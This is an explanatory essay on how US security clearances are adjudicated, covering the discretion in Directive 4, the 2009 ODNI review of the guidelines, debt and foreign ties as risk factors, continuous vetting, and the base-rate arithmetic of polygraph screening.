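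She phones her father every Sunday and her brother a few times a year. She sends her father $250 a month and owns half of his flat, a share worth about $30,000. Three years ago, on a visit, she had dinner with her brother and a friend of his, who asked what her company made. She left the friend off her questionnaire. When the investigator asked about the trip, she described the dinner and said she had forgotten it.

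Two adjudicators, Hall and Ortiz, read the same file. They agree on every fact in it and both apply the guideline on foreign influence, but Hall grants the clearance and Ortiz refuses it.

| Fact | Hall | Ortiz |
|---|---|---|
| Father and brother abroad | Neither has a job that would interest a spy service, so she is unlikely ever to have to choose between them and the United States | The state pays the brother's salary and could threaten it |
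| 22 years in America | With a husband, children and career here, she would put this country first | Weekly calls and monthly payments show that her ties abroad are also strong |
| Share of the flat | Small beside what the couple own in Ohio | One more thing that a foreign government could take away |
| The dinner | An honest lapse, which she corrected when the subject came up | The very kind of contact the form exists to catch, and she mentioned it only when asked |
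| What remains | The ordinary uncertainty about anyone | A doubt, which the directive requires her to resolve against the applicant |

Both decisions are defensible. Under the directive, contact with a relative abroad is a concern if it creates a "heightened" risk of pressure. The concern is reduced if the applicant is "unlikely" to have to choose between the relative and the United States, or if her American ties are "deep and longstanding" enough that she would choose the United States. Hall and Ortiz can cite the same conditions because the directive doesn't specify how to measure any of these terms.

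Their disagreements are of different kinds, however. Whether the brother is at risk depends on how a foreign government behaves, and a counterintelligence report might settle it. They also disagree about whether the engineer forgot the dinner or hid it, which is a question about her motive that probably nothing in any file could settle. The last row of the table is about how much risk is acceptable, and hardly about her. Hall and Ortiz might both put the chance that she would ever give in to pressure at one in 500 and still disagree about whether that is low enough. Ortiz can cite the phrase "any doubt", and Hall can cite "acceptable security risk".

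A supervisor might prefer to compromise by clearing the engineer with an exception that requires her to report any further contact with her brother's friends. This would reduce the risk without settling whose judgment of her was correct.

### Why the guidelines contain no numbers

Directive 4 could have removed some of this disagreement by setting numerical limits, such as a maximum value for foreign property or a ratio of debt to income above which an agency must refuse a clearance. The previous version, the White House's *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information* (2005), explained the lack of such limits by stating that the ability to develop thresholds "is limited by the nature and complexity of human behavior". The matching paragraph of Directive 4 omits that sentence, but the directive doesn't set such limits either.

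The complexity of human behaviour can't be the whole reason the clearance guidelines set no numerical thresholds. Drivers are complicated too, but car insurers can set thresholds for them because they see millions of claims. Known cases of betrayal are so few that nobody can tell whether the risk rises at 20,000 dollars of debt, at 50,000, or not at all. The 2005 guidelines mentioned an applicant's debt-to-income ratio. Academics and other outside experts consulted by ODNI recommended deleting the reference as too specific and not predictive enough, and ODNI's reviewers agreed.

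One argument for discretion is that the same conduct can have very different causes. A fixed debt limit would treat the translator whose insurer refused to pay her husband's medical bills the same as a compulsive gambler. Discretion also allows good qualities to count. The *Adjudicative Desk Reference* (2014), a manual published by the Defense Department's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC), lists social responsibility, self-control and the ability to keep commitments over time as strengths that may outweigh even a drinking problem or serious debt. A published limit would also help a foreign intelligence service, which could tell its recruit to stay just below it.

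Some agencies are still moving in this direction. According to Scripps News' *FBI to consider some applicants with history of prostitution under new* (2026), in August 2026 the FBI stopped automatically rejecting some job applicants with past prostitution encounters and began judging them in context. The change applied to its hiring rules, not the clearance guidelines, but the reasoning is similar.

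The main argument for rules is that the engineer's career should not depend on whether her file reaches Hall or Ortiz. Rules are also easier for outsiders to check. A reviewer can see whether an agency refused everyone above a stated limit, but it is very hard to show that a "common sense judgment" was wrong. Since Paul Meehl's work in the 1950s, psychologists have also repeatedly found that a simple formula usually predicts behaviour at least as well as an expert who has the same facts.

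Discretion also depends on information that adjudicators may not have. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance the Whole Person Concept* (2010) explains that most investigative agencies write abbreviated reports that concentrate almost entirely on problems. An adjudicator weighing an applicant's debts against her strengths may therefore find very little in the file about the strengths. If that is still the usual practice, the whole-person standard works mainly for applicants who know to supply the favourable evidence themselves.

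The Defense Department already uses rules for easy cases. PERSEREC's *Past Achievements* describes software that applies coded rules to background investigation results. From 2009, it automatically approved about 30 percent of Secret-level cases in the defence organisations that used it. The Defense Human Resources Activity (DHRA) maintains that such a system can reliably decide cases without human review if they contain only minor adverse information. But PERSEREC derived the rules from policy and the practice of expert adjudicators, so "reliably" presumably means that the software decides as a careful adjudicator would. Neither the approval rate nor DHRA's claim is evidence that the careful adjudicator would be right.

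Software can approve the cleanest files, and an agency can abandon the worst before anyone has gathered the rest of the evidence, so the whole-person weighing happens mostly in the cases in between.

Psychologists who assess the risk that an offender will be violent again often use a compromise called structured professional judgement. The assessor rates every case on the same list of factors, then makes an overall decision that may depart from the ratings. PERSEREC's *Selected Reports* includes a January 2022 reference guide to these tools. Directive 4 already lists factors but does not require adjudicators to rate an applicant on each one, so Hall and Ortiz may never find out which factor they disagree about.

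### The 2009 review

Whether people or software apply them, the guidelines are useful only if the conditions they list predict how people will treat secrets. ODNI commissioned a review of the 2005 guidelines around 2009, and that review came closer than most official work to examining whether the conditions do. ODNI released the summary report in February 2016 under the Freedom of Information Act.

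For the review, consultants in workplace psychology searched the research literature. Outside experts with no background in security met in day-long groups to discuss allegiance and foreign ties, health and addiction, and crime, while reviewers interviewed academics individually about money. Senior security staff from 17 agencies also described problems they had using the guidelines.

The consultants sorted the evidence they found into three levels:

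- Level 1 concerned actual security breaches, from minor violations to espionage.
- Level 2 concerned comparable misconduct, such as behaviour that damages an employer.
- Level 3 covered anything else of interest, such as whether a personality test predicts later trouble.

They found very little at Level 1. The consultant Jerard Kehoe and his colleagues, whose 2009 paper laid the foundations for the search, knew of no study that had scored the findings of background investigations and then followed the same people to see how they handled secrets. Such a study would be the obvious way to test the guidelines, and without one the review had to rely on analogy.

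Some of the analogies supported current practice. Money problems tend to precede both security violations and related misconduct such as white-collar crime. Adolescent drug use that does not continue into adulthood turned out not to be a risk, which fits the directive's attention to age and recency.

People with criminal records are more likely to break rules at work, but the consultants found no direct evidence on how much more likely they are to commit security violations. The likelihood of recurrence is one of the nine factors in Directive 4, and adjudicators learn to give an old conviction less weight if the person seems unlikely to offend again. That makes sense only if people who are unlikely to commit another crime are also unlikely to mishandle secrets, and the consultants found no direct evidence on that assumption either.

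One outside expert described adjudication as predicting risk, and said nobody could do that without knowing the base rate and how much error the government would accept. Another said that adjudicators need constant feedback and cannot get it, because spying is so rare.

The reviewers planned to accept an indicator if data supported it, failing that if enough professional experience did, and failing that if the connection was self-evident. Without statistics, they treated agreement among the 17 agencies' staff as a sign that the agreed points were valid. This is weak support, because people who seldom learn how their decisions turned out can agree because they have the same training and habits. The review's own experts had just explained why staff don't get this feedback. The review concluded that the guidelines were sound in structure and content. Its evidence could show that they were workable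 and seemed sensible to the people who used them, but not that they identified the right people.

### What the files contained

The review also included counts of the issues investigators found. In one sample, 4,247 applicants had 6,151 issues between them, of which 2,039, about a third, concerned foreign influence and one concerned allegiance. A separate sample contained 463 issues that counted as important, of which 113 concerned money and none concerned allegiance.

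These are counts of concerns in the files, not refusals, and relatives abroad are easy to find because applicants list them on the form. Still, if one issue in 6,151 bears directly on loyalty, the guideline on allegiance can contribute little, and adjudicators must draw nearly all their conclusions from something else.

Different people had serious issues under different guidelines. If trustworthiness were a single trait, the people who drank too much would often be the people who lied and ran up debts. For example, if ten applicants in a hundred had a serious money problem and ten had a serious drinking problem, about one would have both if the problems were unrelated, but four or five might if the same weakness of character caused them.

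The result is not decisive. Employers probably turn away people with several obvious problems before they ever apply, and an agency may stop investigating after it finds one disqualifying fact. Either would make files with several serious issues rare even if a single trait caused those issues. The literature search also found some evidence for a shared cause, since low self-control and low conscientiousness appeared to contribute to both crime and money trouble.

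Whether the risks reflect one trait or several affects how an adjudicator should weigh good against bad. PERSEREC's advice that a person's strengths can outweigh a serious debt makes most sense if the strengths and the debt are evidence about the same trait. If the risks are separate, twenty years of sobriety are weak evidence of whether a man with gambling debts will sell documents, and the adjudicator should count each favourable fact only against the risk it bears on. The mitigating conditions in Directive 4 mostly work this way, because each guideline has its own, but the overall weighing at the end does not.

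ODNI followed some of the review's advice. The 2005 guideline on allegiance opened with a requirement of "unquestioned allegiance". Directive 4 puts the requirement of unquestionable loyalty in the introduction to the whole document, much as the reviewers had wanted. It does not adopt their proposals to rename the allegiance guideline "Acts against the United States" and to add a fourteenth guideline on lying to investigators.

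### Evidence since then

Agencies have since done some of the groundwork for better research. In 2012 the CIA, PERSEREC and the government's counterintelligence office jointly wrote standards for such studies, published as ODNI's *Guidelines for Personnel Security Research*. In October 2022 PERSEREC reviewed the academic literature on predicting misconduct, but a literature review can only cover what other people have measured. Someone inside the government would have to do the study that Kehoe and his colleagues looked for, because only the agencies hold both the investigation files and the records of who later broke the rules.

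Agreement between adjudicators would be much easier to study, because researchers would not need known cases of spying. They could give the same fifty closed files to a dozen adjudicators and count how often their decisions matched. A low match rate would show that an applicant's result depends heavily on who reads the file, though a high rate would not show that the decisions were correct.

The government has tried to produce agreement among adjudicators through training. The *National Security Adjudicator Curriculum* (2011) sets common objectives for a three-course programme that builds up to complex cases involving damaging information. It is not clear how well this works. Discussions among security staff in the 2009 review suggest that experienced people can read the same words differently. They split over whether an alleged crime, without a charge or conviction, should raise a concern.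 Some worried that adjudicators would have to handle frivolous hearsay. Others thought that a stricter word, "evidence", would lead some adjudicators to ignore valid information. The reviewers chose to require evidence but let it include a credible allegation, which leaves each adjudicator to decide what is credible.

PERSEREC's manual gives more help with weighing sources' claims than the loyalty boards had. A source's opinion that someone is irresponsible should not normally support a refusal unless the source can describe specific behaviour, such as leaving a rented flat without notice. If damaging information comes from one person, the adjudicator should consider how that person could know it and whether they have a reason to lie. Seth Richardson's board could do neither in Bailey's case. The manual is advisory, and an agency may not cite it as authority for refusing a clearance.

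Denial rates for each of the thirteen guidelines would show which ones keep people out. The ranking of reasons for revoked clearances that Tully Rinckey summarised dates from 2002, and the counts in the 2009 review cover concerns rather than decisions. Any current rates would depend on the reporting to ODNI that GAO found unreliable. In May 2025 GAO gave ODNI 14 priority recommendations, on clearance data and other matters. ODNI had carried out one of them by the summer of 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026).

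## Checks on money and foreign contacts

Relatives abroad and debts appear in clearance files more often than almost anything else, partly because both are easy to document. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ClearanceJobs reported that finances were the Defense Department's most common reason for denying a clearance.

An agency that counts a debt or a foreign brother against someone needs a theory of how it might lead to betrayal, since neither is a betrayal in itself. For each, the agency has several theories. They call for different evidence, and an answer that resolves the concern under one theory can be useless under another.

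### What an unpaid debt might mean

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Guideline F*, an older version of the financial guideline, gives two reasons for checking an applicant's finances. Someone deep in debt is "at risk of having to engage in illegal acts to generate funds", and wealth with no visible source often comes from crime. Directive 4 keeps both reasons but first adds that people who live beyond their means or ignore their bills may lack self-control or judgement.

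| Theory | What would support it | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt shows poor self-control | Careless spending, ignored bills, unfiled tax returns | Illness, redundancy or fraud caused the debt, and the person dealt with it sensibly |
| Debt gives a recruiter a lever | A large shortfall now, or the fear of one | Enough income to cover it, whatever the cause |
| Sudden wealth is a trace of payment | Large cash deposits, or purchases beyond the person's salary | An inheritance, a spouse's income or another legal source |

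The translator owes 30,000 dollars because her husband fell ill and her insurer refused to pay. If she produces the hospital bills and the insurer's letter, she has answered the worry about self-control, because Directive 4 accepts causes largely beyond a person's control, provided that the person then acted responsibly. But she still owes the money, and a recruiter could tempt her with cash whatever caused the debt. Agreeing to a repayment plan would show good faith, but it may leave her with less to live on.

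Paying off the whole debt would end her need for money, but if she did so in a single month on a translator's salary, the agency would want to know where the money came from.

ODNI's reviewers noticed part of this problem in their 2011 summary. They wrote that good-faith efforts to repay count in an applicant's favour morally, but a clearance is a practical decision, and the agency still has to ask whether the person is vulnerable. They thought this was a psychological question that might arise from the financial record but couldn't be answered from it. They also pointed out that some people with healthy finances are terrified of ruin. That fear won't appear on a credit report, but it may make them as vulnerable as debt would.

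Most of the mitigating conditions in Directive 4 address the worry about self-control. They include financial counselling that is working, a genuine effort to repay, a reasonable dispute over the debt, and keeping to an agreement with the tax authorities. A legal source of income addresses the worry about payment. None of the conditions directly measures how badly the person needs money today.

Even responsibility can be hard to judge. American median house prices rose in every year but one between 1963 and 2007, so someone who bought in 2007 had good reason to expect prices to keep rising. By 2009 they had fallen 12.6 percent. ODNI's reviewers distinguished these unlucky buyers from naive ones, who had taken mortgages they could not afford once the interest rate rose and would have got into trouble anyway.

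Directive 4 is more lenient toward some naive borrowers, because it lists predatory lending as a possible excuse for the first time. ClearanceJobs (2017) linked the change to the housing crash. Adjudicators may therefore see someone who signed for a ruinous mortgage as a poor judge of risk or as a victim, depending on how much they blame the lender. The Department of Defense applies the new text to any contractor's case decided on or after 8 June 2017, so an employee who lost a house in 2009 could still rely on it.

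Officials can also excuse hardship more broadly when it affects many people at once. During the pandemic, William Evanina, then the government's counterintelligence chief, directed agencies to treat hardship caused by COVID-19 as a mitigating factor.

### Taxes and unexplained wealth

Investigators find out whether an applicant filed tax returns mainly from the applicant's required answers on the form and from tax records the applicant allows them to see. A credit report does not show this.

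Tax trouble also differs from ordinary debt in the grounds it gives for refusing a clearance. In a paper finished in January 2010, consultants to ODNI examined whether each of the nine disqualifying conditions in the financial guideline of the time depended on evidence about future behaviour or could stand on policy alone. Only two had much support from policy: dishonest practices such as embezzlement, and failing to file returns or filing fraudulent ones. An agency can therefore refuse a man for having ignored the tax office for six years, but it can refuse the translator only on a prediction about future behaviour.

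Unlike the other financial concerns, unexplained wealth is a question the agency still has to answer. ODNI's reviewers thought an agency should never refuse anyone for "unexplained affluence" as such. If the source turns out to be legal, the concern disappears, and if it is illegal, the agency should act on the crime.

Some applicants cannot document where their money came from, and others would rather not say. The directive's rule that any doubt counts against the applicant would then lead to a refusal on the ground that the reviewers called illegitimate. It's also hard to decide in advance how much wealth needs explaining, because a new car that looks like a payment after an arrest would have seemed ordinary before it.

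### How well debt predicts betrayal

The Federation of American Scientists lists the consultants' paper on money as an appendix to the summary report. The paper's strongest direct evidence linking money trouble to spying was a 2003 dissertation by Terry Thompson. He compared 40 convicted or otherwise known spies with 40 members of the intelligence agencies of the same sex, age, education, and marital and military status. Nineteen of the spies and four of the others had a record of serious money trouble, such as bankruptcy, foreclosure or payments more than 90 days late.

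The gap is large, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. Thompson's comparison group worked for agencies that had presumably turned away applicants with worse finances. He also gathered his information after the spies had been caught, so it does not show what an adjudicator would have seen in their files when they applied. The consultants noted that neither his study nor the others they found showed how accurately people's finances predict what they will do.

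Even if the figures are right and one clearance holder in 50,000 is a spy, the chance for a holder with serious money trouble would be about one in 10,500, which is nearly five times the overall rate but still tiny. ODNI's reviewers concluded that financial data could at most predict "a slightly increased susceptibility to espionage".

Debt may be better at predicting smaller offences. One study followed 2,519 employees of the federal prison service who had answered questions about bankruptcies, tax liens and overdue debts. Of those who admitted to such a problem, 33.1 percent later had a case of financial misconduct on their work record, compared with 18.1 percent of the rest. But this misconduct included failing to pay debts, as well as theft and misuse of official credit cards, so the difference partly reflects people continuing to leave debts unpaid.

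The 2009 review found that serious problems of different kinds seldom occur in the same person, which is also evidence against treating debt as a sign of generally weak character. Financial issues overlapped with the other guidelines more than any other kind of issue did, yet at most 12 of the 113 people with important financial issues had an important issue of another kind. The self-control theory seems to explain only some debts.

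The evidence on mitigation is even thinner, as the consultants found no research on whether any mitigating condition makes a security violation less likely. They did find research on whether people get into the same financial trouble again. Between 19 and 34 percent did after bankruptcy counselling, and 92 percent did after treatment for compulsive gambling. A counselling certificate ought therefore to count for much less if gambling caused the debt.

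Gambling is also the case where the theories about self-control and need agree. Compulsive gamblers are two and a half times as likely as recreational ones to have committed a crime in the past year, and as many as one in five embezzle. ODNI's reviewers considered embezzlement roughly equivalent to spying, since an embezzler also steals secretly from an employer who trusts him.

A clean credit report is weak evidence too. Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that good and bad conduct at work are partly separate and have different causes, so the absence of money trouble removes one reason for doubt but does not show that someone is reliable.

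### Relatives, property and passports

The guideline on foreign influence covers two main dangers, that ties abroad may divide a person's allegiance or let somebody manipulate or coerce her. ODNI's reviewers also described a more ordinary risk, that she will tell a relative too much without meaning any harm. People do this with American relatives too, but with a relative abroad the agency has less idea where the information will go next. The reviewers thought the extra danger might be slight if the relative is a private citizen with no official connections.

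Divided loyalty and vulnerability to coercion are easy to confuse because relatives abroad can be evidence of both. For example, a journalist who fled a dictatorship, became an American citizen and hates the government he escaped is clearly loyal to the United States. But his parents still live under that government, and its secret police know their address, so he is also among the easiest applicants to threaten.

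The evidence that would reassure an agency about the applicant also depends on the danger it has in mind. Evidence of his devotion to the United States addresses divided loyalty but does not make his parents any safer. Moving them to Ohio would nearly remove the threat without making him any more loyal. Directive 4 lists both kinds of reassurance together, so an adjudicator can cite his deep American ties even when the concern is that someone could coerce him by threatening his parents.

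The country matters for the same reason. The guideline directs adjudicators to consider whether the country targets Americans to obtain secrets or has a link to terrorism. An applicant may love a brother in Ottawa as much as a brother in Tehran, but few people expect the Canadian police to arrest her brother to put pressure on her. Considering the country makes good sense when the concern is coercion, but the reason is less obvious when the concern is divided loyalty, because a person can put a friendly country ahead of the United States, and ODNI's reviewers held that a betrayal matters whoever benefits from it.

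Contact itself is a poor measure of either danger. Weekly calls abroad were once expensive and unusual enough to attract attention, but they are now routine. The guideline allows for contact "so casual and infrequent" that it creates little risk, but most people's contact with their parents is more than casual. Prompt reporting also helps. Clearance holders must report private trips abroad and many foreign contacts, and someone who reports an awkward approach at once gives the agency a chance to deal with it.

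A foreign government can pressure someone who owns property there by threatening to confiscate or tax it. Other foreign holdings may mean very little, such as a bank account that a frequent traveller keeps for convenience. ODNI's reviewers borrowed a distinction from social psychology between attachments that people keep for some benefit and attachments that are part of who they are. For example, a man might keep a second citizenship only because foreigners cannot inherit his uncle's farm. If the uncle sells the farm, the man no longer has that reason for the attachment. Until then, the government can use the farm to pressure him, and it could bias him if, say, his job is to analyse that country's politics.

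Dual citizenship is hard to interpret, partly because people do not always choose it. At the time of the review, an Iranian could give up citizenship only after turning 25, completing military service and getting permission from the Council of Ministers, which was difficult. In one survey, 43 percent of first-generation American citizens from Cuba wrongly described themselves as dual citizens, although the law made that impossible. Someone may also hold a second passport only to visit her mother abroad, since most countries, including the United States, require their citizens to enter on that country's passport.

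ODNI's paper on foreign ties, which consultants finished in September 2009, cited two large studies in which dual citizens in the United States and Canada felt less attached to their new country. The paper treated this as support for the guidelines' caution, assuming that national identity and political involvement indicate attachment. The summary report was more sceptical because dual citizens in the American study also tended to speak weaker English, which might explain why they voted less and would not be typical of people applying for secret work. Nobody had shown that dual citizens were worse at protecting secrets.

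The rules have since moved closer to the sceptics' view. A PERSEREC study of the 1997 guidelines found the one on foreign preference, which covers dual citizenship, among the least adequate and the financial one among the most adequate. Under Directive 4, a second citizenship is not disqualifying by itself, but it becomes a concern if it conflicts with American interests or the person hides it.

### What the research found about foreign ties

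The consultants found no research on whether foreign ties predict later violations of security rules. They still concluded that the evidence supported the guidelines' general approach, mainly because foreign ties and divided loyalties appear in so many known spy cases. They added that thousands of clearance holders must have similar ties and never spy.

The most useful finding from the psychological research suggested that many people hold two national identities without feeling any conflict between them, whereas the guidelines assume that attachment to one country weakens attachment to the other. Some people blend the two identities. Others keep them apart, and feel American at work in Virginia and Korean at a family wedding in Seoul. The summary report's concern about the second group was limited to the foreign setting, where a person might protect secrets less carefully. That concern was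 a conjecture, because no study had connected these ways of managing identity with security.

One experiment came close to official work. Participants rated other people's performance, supposedly to help decide whether grants should go to foreign or American students. Participants with a foreign identity were more lenient towards people who shared it. But everyone who identified strongly with a group favoured that group, and having a foreign identity made no difference by itself. The result concerns group loyalty in general, so an agency could apply it to graduates of the Naval Academy as well as to people with foreign ties.

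The consultants recommended that adjudicators look at how an applicant had behaved when two attachments conflicted. They also proposed a structured scale covering the source and strength of the applicant's foreign identity and the applicant's relationship with the American government. This approach would help assess loyalty but not the danger to the journalist's parents, which depends on what the secret police do.

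### Who carries the burden

Directive 4 states that the government does not discriminate by national origin in clearance decisions. Under its guideline on foreign influence, however, an applicant's foreign connections can raise a concern even if the applicant has done nothing. ODNI's reviewers wrote that "it is enough to have a foreign relative or business interest". They sorted foreign connections into seven kinds, three of which normally did not apply to applicants with long-settled American families: foreign family, foreign citizenship and foreign national identity. The questionnaire of the time asked about the citizenship of 16 types of relatives.

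By 2008 more than one American citizen in six was foreign-born or the child of an immigrant. The government needed many of them because it was looking for people who spoke the languages and understood the cultures of countries that threatened it. Until Intelligence Community Directive 704 removed the rule, anyone with a close relative who was not an American citizen needed a waiver to see the intelligence agencies' most closely held information.

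Naturalised citizens made up 35 percent of the spies in PERSEREC's list of cases from 1990 to 2007, but they were the subjects of only 3.5 percent of the government's top-level background investigations in 2009 and 5.9 percent in the first half of 2010. This seems to be a strong argument for giving them extra scrutiny.

But 35 percent of that list is 13 people. If three million people held clearances and one in twenty of them was naturalised, at most about one in 11,500 of the 150,000 naturalised holders was a known spy, compared with about one in 120,000 of the rest. Naturalised holders would then be about ten times as likely to be known spies, but suspecting any one of them would almost always be a mistake. The true rates were lower, because people joined and left the workforce over those 18 years and some of the spies never held a clearance. Investigators may also have caught more immigrants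 because they looked harder at them. ODNI's reviewers called it "insupportable" to suggest a meaningful connection between spying and something as common as naturalised citizenship.

Security officials reasonably reply that the guideline concerns the conduct of foreign governments, some of which target families. The Chinese and Iranian governments have both detained people to put pressure on their relatives abroad. Most of the known targets of this pressure are dissidents and journalists rather than American officials, but the method would work on officials too, so an agency that ignored it would leave its staff exposed.

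The record of caught spies only partly supports this reply. Of the 13 or so spies since 1990 who were recruited rather than volunteering, foreign intelligence officers approached eight, acquaintances four and a family member one. This suggests that relatives rarely do the recruiting, but the counts don't cover how often an intelligence officer mentioned a relative while making his offer.

The government has poorly handled the question of whether China concentrates on Chinese Americans. In May 2022 an ODNI report cited an intelligence assessment that apparently found Chinese intelligence does not give them priority. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, requested a copy. More than two years later ODNI released emails which, according to Cato, revealed that no such assessment existed. That leaves the claim unsupported but does not show it to be false.

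The best-known case is Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In the late 1990s, intelligence suggested that China had stolen secrets from American weapons laboratories, and investigators focused on Lee. They had some grounds, because he had failed to report an approach by Chinese weapons scientists on a trip to Beijing in 1988, which would count against anyone. But Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, later said that Lee's ethnicity had been a major reason for suspecting him.

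In December 1999, prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling classified data, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. They never charged him with passing anything to China. He pleaded guilty to one count in September 2000, and the judge apologised to him for his detention. By then the affair had led the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, to start polygraph screening of its staff (Cumming 2003, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*).

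A security officer could fairly have refused Lee access for copying secret files onto portable tapes, or for the unreported approach, but neither showed that he was the source of the suspected theft. The case is a warning that investigators can easily mistake evidence of carelessness for evidence of espionage once they suspect a particular country.

Some State Department employees faced a milder burden. For years the department attached "assignment restrictions" to their clearances, which barred them from serving in a particular country or working on its affairs. Asian American diplomats complained that this kept them away from the places they knew best. Andy Kim, now a senator from New Jersey, has said that the department banned him from working on Korea even though he had never applied to do so. Secretary of State Antony Blinken ended the practice in 2023.

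There was a case, unrelated to loyalty, for restricting some postings. When dual citizens visit their other country, even on official American business, its government may hold them to all the obligations of its own citizens. This argument does not apply to Americans whose only connection to a country is that their parents were born there.

In 2011 ODNI's reviewers described government-wide figures on the naturalised share of clearance holders as "elusive". Without those figures, nobody could calculate whether agencies refused naturalised applicants more often. The result would also depend on which applicants were compared. Comparing naturalised and other applicants with the same debts and the same relatives in the same country would reveal prejudice among adjudicators, but it would miss the effect of the guideline itself, which falls on anyone with relatives abroad.

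### Continuous vetting

Agencies used to reinvestigate Top Secret holders every five or six years and Secret holders every ten, and relied on holders to report changes in between. Automated checks have largely replaced these periodic reinvestigations. They cover criminal activity, terrorism, credit, suspicious financial transactions, foreign travel, public filings and clearance status.

Even one missed loan or card payment can cause a file to be flagged. According to Tully Legal, Tully Rinckey's website, a second mortgage can too, though it is legal and may have paid for a new roof. The growing backlog of alerts awaiting investigation does not show how many are serious.

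The case for constant checking is strongest for sudden wealth. ODNI's reviewers thought finances were a better guide to current spying than to future spying, because large cash transactions and sharp changes in a credit profile might expose someone a foreign service was paying. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, was short of money when he started spying and became conspicuously rich later. Both happened after the CIA hired him, so a check at hiring could not have caught either.

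Much of the information these checks collect is about debt. A spy who pays off his credit cards with the money he is paid for spying will improve his credit report, and he may never trigger an alert if he keeps the rest in cash and spends it slowly. Alerts about missed payments will mostly concern people who have lost a job, fallen ill or forgotten a bill.

Foreign ties are even harder to monitor automatically. A database can record that the engineer from Ohio flew to see her father, but not that her brother has left his university for a job with the intelligence service, or that someone has threatened him. The agency will probably learn about either only if she knows and reports it.

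## Polygraph screening and the arithmetic of rare spies

No database records whether the engineer from Ohio is hiding something about her brother. For some sensitive posts, an agency tries to find out by asking her about spying and leaks while she is connected to a polygraph, a machine that records changes in breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating. The examiner hopes to learn from these readings whether she is lying, instead of guessing at her motives from her conduct.

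The best-known review of whether polygraph screening works is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The Council is the research arm of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The Department of Energy commissioned the review after it started testing its staff in 1999. At the time, 11 federal agencies used polygraphs to screen employees.

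### What the machine records

According to Cumming, a polygraph records breathing with rubber tubes around the chest and abdomen, sweating with two small metal plates on the fingers, and pulse and blood pressure with a cuff. The examiner asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and the machine produces a continuous record called a chart.

Supporters of the polygraph believe that the body reacts more strongly when a person lies, though even they do not claim that the machine detects lies directly. Because some people react strongly to everything, the examiner compares a person's reactions to different questions.

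The relevant questions are about what the agency wants to know, such as whether an employee has ever given classified information to someone who should not have it. The comparison questions are about small misdeeds that most people have committed, such as breaking a minor traffic law. In theory, an honest employee worries more about the comparison questions, because she can truthfully deny leaking secrets, while a spy worries more about the relevant ones.

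The examiner scores the difference between the two reactions from +3 to −3, with a negative score if the relevant question produced the stronger reaction. Suppose the engineer sweats far more at the question about secrets, her blood pressure rises slightly more, and her breathing changes equally at both questions. The examiner might score these −3, −1 and 0, then add the scores from the rest of the test. The engineer fails if the total is below one cut-off, passes if it is above a higher one, and gets an inconclusive result if it is in between.

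A different kind of test doesn't require the examiner to interpret unease. A detective who knows that a burglar entered through the bathroom window can read out a list of possible entrances and see whether a suspect reacts most to the right one. *Lie Detection and the Polygraph*, the opening chapter of the Council's report, explains that agencies cannot use this method for ordinary screening because they are not investigating a known event, so the examiner has no secret details to ask about.

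### Why arousal is not deception

If the engineer's pulse jumps at the question about secrets, she may be lying. She may also be afraid of a false accusation, or wondering whether anything she said at the dinner with her brother's friend counts. The National Research Council concluded that the reactions a polygraph records "are not uniquely related to deception".

Polygraph screening makes this worse because the questions have to be general. Two employees who have made the same trivial slip may disagree about whether a question covers it, so one stays calm while the other reacts.

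The result also depends on how the examiner treats and questions the person being tested. Before the test, the examiner goes through the questions with her and may try to convince her that the machine will catch any lie, sometimes with a deceptive demonstration. A hostile examiner may make her tense, just as some people's blood pressure rises in a doctor's surgery. If her reaction to one question stands out, the examiner asks her to explain it and may test her again.

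Even reading the finished chart takes judgement. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz that the National Research Council describes, six experienced interpreters read the charts of 30 people, half of whom had committed a mock crime. They rated their confidence in each person's guilt on an eight-step scale. If all six had used the same cutoff for guilt, the most cautious would have wrongly accused 27 percent of the innocent people and the least cautious 76 percent.

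A guilty person may also react too little. People can deliberately change all the reactions that the machine records, and the Council found enough research to worry that training could teach them to pass. Spies have the strongest reason to learn this, and a foreign service can train them.

With job applicants, an agency also has to predict how someone will treat secrets, but a polygraph can at best show that the person is lying about the past, such as old drug use. The Council found no explicit theory connecting the two and knew of no study that compared recruits' scores with their later security violations. The test was supposed to look beyond conduct to the mind, but here the agency still has to infer future conduct from past conduct.

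### What a failed test means

Suppose an employee fails. The chance that she is a spy depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity is the share of spies who fail the test.
- The false-positive rate is the share of loyal people who fail it.
- The base rate, as before, is the share of spies in the group.

The positive predictive value is the share of those who fail who really are spies:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

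The numerator is the number of spies who fail, and the denominator is the number of all employees who fail. In the Council's main example, an agency tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The test's sensitivity is 80 percent, so 8 spies fail. Its false-positive rate is about 16 percent, so 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees fail too. Of the 1,606 people who fail, 8 are spies, or about 0.5 percent. The rest are innocent of spying, though some may have lied about something else.

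Now suppose the police give the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones fail, so 83 percent of those who fail are guilty. The test is no more accurate than before, but the police already had reasons to suspect these people.

A more accurate test helps much less than a higher base rate. The National Research Council measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious on the test than a randomly chosen honest person, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The table shows the chance that someone who fails is guilty if the examiners set the cut-off so that half of the guilty fail.

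| Accuracy | One guilty person in 1,000 | Half guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.4% | 81% |
| 0.90 | 1.4% | 94% |

Among employees, improving the test's accuracy index from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the share of positive results that are correct from 0.4 to 1.4 percent. Using the weaker test on suspects instead raises it from 0.4 to 81 percent. The Council thought a screening polygraph was very unlikely to reach even 0.90 in real use.

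Someone who knows polygraphs only from criminal cases can therefore be right that they are useful there and badly wrong about screening. With 8 of the 10 spies failing the test, spies would make up at least half of all failures only if no more than about one loyal employee in 1,250 failed. In the Council's example, about one loyal employee in six fails.

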